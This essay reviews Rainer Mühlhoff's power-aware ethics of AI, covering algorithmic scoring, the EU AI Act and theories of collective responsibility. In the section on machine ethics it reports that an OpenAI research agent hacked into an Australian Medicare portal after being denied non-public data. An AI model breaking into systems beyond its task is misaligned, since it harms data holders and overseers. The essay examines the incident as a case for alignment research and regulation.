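States also sorted individuals by statistics long before AI. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Bernard Harcourt describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. In 1928 Burgess published a list of 21 factors, including a man's work record and the type of neighbourhood he came from, and gave a point for each favourable one. Illinois soon used such tables in parole decisions. They had much in common with COMPAS but could be worked out by hand. Eubanks goes back further, to the county poorhouses of the nineteenth century and the charity workers who investigated families to separate the "deserving" poor from the rest. She calls the new systems a "digital poorhouse" and sees them mainly as a continuation of the old institution with better technology, while Mühlhoff sees a turn.

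Mühlhoff's book contains the beginning of a reply, because it treats the prediction gap as part of a wider shift from classical statistics to a "culture of prediction". Mühlhoff takes a related contrast between two kinds of modelling from the statistician Leo Breiman. In "data modelling", researchers assume a formula for the process that produced the data and estimate its parameters. In "algorithmic modelling", they build something that only imitates the process and judge it by how well it predicts. But logistic regression is one of Breiman's examples of the older kind, and the Austrian model was a logistic regression. Burgess was also already crossing the prediction gap with his points, so if the new governance is defined by the move from a population to a single case, it is about a century old.

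A better reply is that a government with linked databases can score people who have applied for nothing and whom nobody suspects. Burgess needed someone to collect 21 facts about each man, so in practice a parole board could score only prisoners whose files it already had. The Dutch system SyRI was an attempt to score people from linked databases. The law behind it allowed agencies to combine 17 categories of data, including taxes, benefits, debts, housing and education, to flag people in selected areas for possible fraud. The authorities targeted poor neighbourhoods and did not tell the people they had flagged. On 5 February 2020, eight weeks before Mühlhoff's essay, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life, mainly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

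SyRI comes closer than the other systems to what Foucault meant by regulating a population, and it makes the claim of novelty credible. It also needed no platform. These cases give less support to the idea of virtual strata, because the disadvantaged groups were mostly familiar ones, such as women, older workers, foreigners and the poor. That may be partly because journalists and auditors test for the groups they can name. Hardly anybody would think to check whether a model consistently disadvantaged people with some odd combination of forty characteristics.

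### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned two practices close to Mühlhoff's theme. The first is social scoring by governments or companies. Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics is banned if it leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The second is predicting that a particular person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or on personality traits. Police may still use a model to support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts about a crime. Software that sends patrols to a "dangerous" district generally falls outside the ban, because the ban concerns predictions about individual people.

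The Act permits most other public scoring but classes it as "high-risk". This includes systems that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits or has to pay them back. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. Amsterdam's model and the Dutch childcare model would probably both have been high-risk. The Austrian system is closer to banned scoring. One example of banned scoring in the Commission's February 2025 guidelines is a labour agency that allocates support partly by characteristics with no apparent connection to that purpose. The AMS could argue that age and health affect a person's chances of finding work.

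The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits, policing, credit and similar uses, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, gives the same date for the start of the rights assessments. He also describes a method that the Commission has meanwhile given to EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, and may not average across rights, so a gain for one right cannot hide damage to another.

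The amendment added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Its addition on bias is more relevant to public scoring. The preamble mentions tools that assess applications for permits and licences and may shut certain groups out of public services. Authorities that use such tools may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct a bias, but the European Union does not require them to look for one. Mühlhoff would probably regard this as the wrong remedy, since he does not see sorting as a correctable defect. He also criticises the Act for exempting freely released models from some of its rules, though that exemption does not cover high-risk uses.

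A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, they and its developer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A welfare office that starts scoring applicants in November 2027 therefore has almost three years to comply, while a bank that starts scoring borrowers that month never has to, provided it leaves its system as it is.

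## An ethics of AI that starts from power

Mühlhoff doubts that the ethics of AI can address cases where the law lets a bank keep an old scoring system indefinitely. In the abstract of his 2020 article, he thinks the field is at an "impasse" over large social and economic trends. As he described the impasse five years later in *The Ethics of AI*, critics accuse the field of "ethics washing", and it has no means of confronting the power that the AI industry has concentrated in a few hands.

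### The impasse

A company or government engages in ethics washing when it publishes principles to look responsible and put off binding rules. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. That year the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the term about the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had been asked to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control, but the group's published guidelines contained no red lines.

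Mühlhoff blames the way applied ethics takes a general theory, such as utilitarianism, and applies it to a particular field. A company can easily buy this kind of ethics as a service. A philosopher writes the guidelines, and the developers don't have to think about the ethics themselves. Researchers who find biases in a product can end up providing the same kind of service for free, since the company corrects the error rates and nobody asks whether it should be scoring people at all. The sociologist Bianca Prietl made a related complaint from feminist technology studies. In the English title of her article *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* (Prietl, 2021), she charges that current critiques of digitalisation "preserve power".

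The guidelines have been more useful than this suggests. The preamble of the EU's AI Act refers to the expert group's principles, and the Act bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines. The ban required binding law, which is what Mühlhoff wants, but the ethicists seem to have helped bring it about. His diagnosis probably fits 2020 better than the present.

### Critique first, judgement second

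Mühlhoff calls his alternative a "power-aware" ethics, and the book ends with a manifesto for it. This ethics has two steps. The first is critique, by which he means asking how something people now take for granted came about, who gains from it, and what part one plays in it. The second step, taken only after that, is to judge what is good or bad and propose rules.

For Amsterdam's welfare model, an applied ethicist might begin by asking which groups' error rates the city should equalise. A power-aware ethicist would begin by asking why the city looks for fraud among welfare applicants in particular, who gains from this, and whether the applicants had any say. Mühlhoff thinks people who skip these questions risk becoming complicit with the status quo. He also warns his fellow scholars in the tradition of Foucault, who are often reluctant to judge anything, that endless questioning is "politically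 toothless".

Mühlhoff extends this kind of critique to the term "AI", which he regards as a label that sells products and attracts funding. He proposes to define today's AI as a project to capture people's cognitive skills through their everyday behaviour, and calls it "Human-Aided AI". The ESP Game, in which unpaid players labelled pictures, is a clear case. He chooses this definition because it draws attention to the people such systems depend on, and he admits that the choice is political. Such a definition risks working best on the examples that suggested it. It suits search engines and social media well, but it fits the Austrian model for job seekers less well, because that model used employment and insurance records, which can only loosely be called captured cognitive skills.

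### How users sustain the system

Foucault sees power in every relation in which some people act on what others do, whereas people commonly think of it as something that a ruler or a company has and others lack. Mühlhoff adopts Foucault's view in his fourth chapter, so he asks how countless small relations, including those between users and their devices, settle into a stable system. Such a system exists only in what its members do, but it also influences what they want and how they see themselves, so they tend to keep it going. Foucault calls this influence "subjectification", with two meanings of "subject" in mind: someone under another's control, and someone tied to an identity of their own.

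A person who enjoys her phone and freely provides data for predictive models is therefore part of the power that Mühlhoff describes. He argues that the design of the phone and its apps has helped to form her wishes. Commercial designers, he says, assume that users act more on impulse than on reasoning, feel helpless when faced with technical details, and readily treat a device as if it had a will of its own. In his account, people who spend years with products built on these assumptions come to resemble the users the designers imagined. He calls this form of power "capture" and distinguishes it from the "subordination" of workers who label data for very low pay, mainly because of economic need rather than the influence of design.

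This theory is hard to test, because a contented user could be evidence either of free choice or of successful shaping. A change Apple made in April 2021 comes fairly close to a test. Until then, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless the user found the setting that limited it. Afterwards each app had to ask for permission, and most people refused. Their earlier participation evidently owed a lot to design, as Mühlhoff would expect. But the design can't have shaped their wishes very deeply if most of them refused once they were asked.

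The account is also less useful for understanding the public systems that the 2020 article discusses. Dutch parents handed over their data because they needed the money and the tax authority would not pay without the information. This looks more like the ordinary authority of a state over people who depend on it, which is neither capture nor the subordination of a click-worker, and a theory of users explains little about it.

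### Responsibility without blame

If a system exists only in what millions of people do, they seem to be in some way responsible for it. Mühlhoff accepts this but denies that the responsibility divides into individual shares, since no single user's data is necessary to a model. He therefore rejects the idea of "distributed responsibility", in which designers, investors and users each bear a small part.

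Mühlhoff turns instead to Hannah Arendt and the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Arendt held that guilt is always personal, whereas people bear political responsibility as members of a community, even for things they have not done. Young applied a similar idea to injustices without a culprit. In her main example, a single mother faces homelessness because rents are high, cheap flats are far from her work, and a landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. Everyone she deals with has followed the rules and may even have been kind to her. It would be pointless to look for someone to punish, but those who take part in the housing market share a responsibility to change it.

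Users of digital services are not yet a group that could do this. Mühlhoff calls them a "series", a concept Young took from Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre's example was a queue at a bus stop, where people do the same thing side by side without a common purpose. Users would leave this state by recognising the combined effect of their habits and acting together politically, above all by demanding strict regulation of the industry.

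This is also why he denies blaming individual users. Governments shift their own task onto consumers when they urge people to shop sustainably instead of regulating polluters, and he does not want to repeat this with data. He says his aim is not necessarily to get people to delete Google from their phones. He is equally wary of leaving everything to politicians, because people who think their own conduct doesn't matter may become resigned.

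Mühlhoff's vocabulary makes the denial less convincing. He calls users "accomplices", describes their use of big tech companies' services as "reckless", and treats their collective behaviour as "ethically blameworthy". Arendt wanted to keep such language out of political responsibility, because she thought that where all are guilty, nobody is. It would be simpler to base the responsibility on citizenship alone. Mühlhoff already includes people who avoid digital services, so use cannot be what makes someone responsible. Citizenship would also cover the public systems, because Dutch voters had some responsibility for their tax authority whether or not they used social media.

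The manifesto gives users, voters, politicians and ethicists different tasks but offers no way of weighing one person's duty against another's, so it remains unclear who should do how much. Young thought that people should weigh their duties by considering how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and how well they can act with others. By these measures, a manager at a data company should do far more than a pensioner with a phone.

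Mühlhoff also claims, too sweepingly, that much of Western ethics is of little use here because it deals with single agents and their choices. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. An ethics of individual choice can thus deal with collective harm, but this means telling each person that they have acted wrongly, which Mühlhoff wants to avoid.

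### Machine ethics and the Medicare breach

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave morally. For Mühlhoff, its central issues include the "control problem" and the "value alignment problem", that is, how to ensure that an autonomous system's decisions fit human values. He thinks the whole approach gives in to the habit of treating machines as people. An early example is how people responded to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned their statements back into questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew what it was but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

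His other objection to the alignment debate is that, like the debate about self-driving cars, it distracts from the scoring already going on. He argues that if anything needs aligning, it is the companies that build and use AI, and that the way to do this is regulation. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025), his summary of the book's last chapter, he demands that AI ethics "move beyond debates of alignment".

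This is harder to accept given that an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

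Mühlhoff could reply that the company's choices explain most of this, without anyone having to think of the agent as a person. OpenAI ran the agent without the safeguards that its public models usually have. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not write to the agency responsible until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

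The reply explains why the agent was in a position to do harm and why Australia heard of it so late, but not why a program with a research task broke into a server. That is a question about alignment, and we can ask it without believing that the agent has thoughts or moral duties. Mühlhoff's objection to treating machines as persons therefore doesn't apply to much of alignment research. His own view of technology supports such research. He criticises the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld for concluding that AI is a mere tool because it has no mind. He insists that the effects of a technology always go beyond what its owners intend and can control, and the Medicare breach is a good example.

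The two concerns hardly compete in Australia's planned law. Information Age describes a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies, and a possible new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. These duties fall on companies, as Mühlhoff would want. They also cover misalignment: ABC News (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*, writes that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior" quickly. Courts would also need evidence of which steps work to decide which ones are reasonable.

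They do compete for attention, and here Mühlhoff has a point. Services Australia, the agency whose portal the agent entered, ran the Robodebt scheme under an earlier name. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme used crude averages of people's yearly income to claim that they had received too much welfare. It unlawfully demanded at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. Robodebt went on for four years, whereas the government announced a regulator within two months of learning about a breach with minor effects. The planned standards are for companies with the most advanced models, so they would not have stopped Robodebt. Still, it seems possible to care about both. Metzinger's 2019 red lines already included state scoring alongside AI that people cannot control.

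### What makes power wrong

If power is present in every relation, we cannot object to an arrangement merely because it involves power. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser raised this problem in 1981, in *Foucault on Modern Power*. She admired Foucault's descriptions of how modern power works, but asked why, on his account, anyone ought to resist domination rather than submit to it. He called so many things power that he could no longer say which kinds were acceptable. Jürgen Habermas took up her criticism in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) and called Foucault's position "cryptonormative", meaning that it relies on moral standards it does not state or defend.

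Mühlhoff partly concedes the point when he adds a second, normative step to Foucault's method. But a critic could object that the first step already requires judgement, because anyone who looks for exploitation in a scoring system must have some idea of what counts as exploitation. In the second step, Mühlhoff appeals to equality, privacy, autonomy and Aristotle's idea of a good life. Most readers will share these values, but they can conflict. An insurer may think it fair that careful drivers pay less, and it too can appeal to equal treatment.

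Mühlhoff writes that the book addresses "sympathetic readers" and does not aim to win over sceptics by compelling argument, because agreement about good and bad first needs a shared sensibility. This makes some sense, since few people have changed their politics because of a proof, and a movement needs allies more than refuted opponents. But Mühlhoff wants regulation, and a law also binds insurers who disagree with it. People whom the state is going to restrict can reasonably expect reasons that do not presuppose their sympathy.

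Mühlhoff's treatment of opposing beliefs has a related weakness. He asks where the belief that AI systems act autonomously came from and whose interests it serves, and sees no point in calling it flawed. These questions are good, but the answers do not settle whether the belief is true. The belief may well help companies advertise their products, and an agent did break into the Medicare portal without anyone telling it to.

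Reviews of *The Ethics of AI* are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how sceptics have responded. Foucault News, a site for readers of Foucault, announced the book in *Rainer Mühlhoff, The Ethics of AI* with the publisher's description. His German book on AI and fascism has drawn more attention. Mühlhoff's *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)* lists an interview with the newspaper *FAZ* and a review on the social science site *Soziopolis*, both in 2026.

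Foucault offered a partial answer to the problem of norms. In a 1984 interview he distinguished power relations, which the people involved can still change or reverse, from "states of domination", in which the relations have become so fixed that this is hardly possible. On that view, a score is worse the less the person scored can do about it, which fits the contrast between a bank's customer and a welfare applicant. But this gives no reason why people should be able to change the relations they live in. Fraser later proposed a standard that comes closer to giving one, "participatory parity", by which social arrangements are just if they allow everybody to take part in social life as peers. Mühlhoff could adopt it without giving up much, since he calls in the abstract for an alliance with social and political philosophy and already asks in his manifesto who gets a hearing. The Dutch childcare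 system would clearly fail this test, because parents could not dispute scores that nobody had explained to them.
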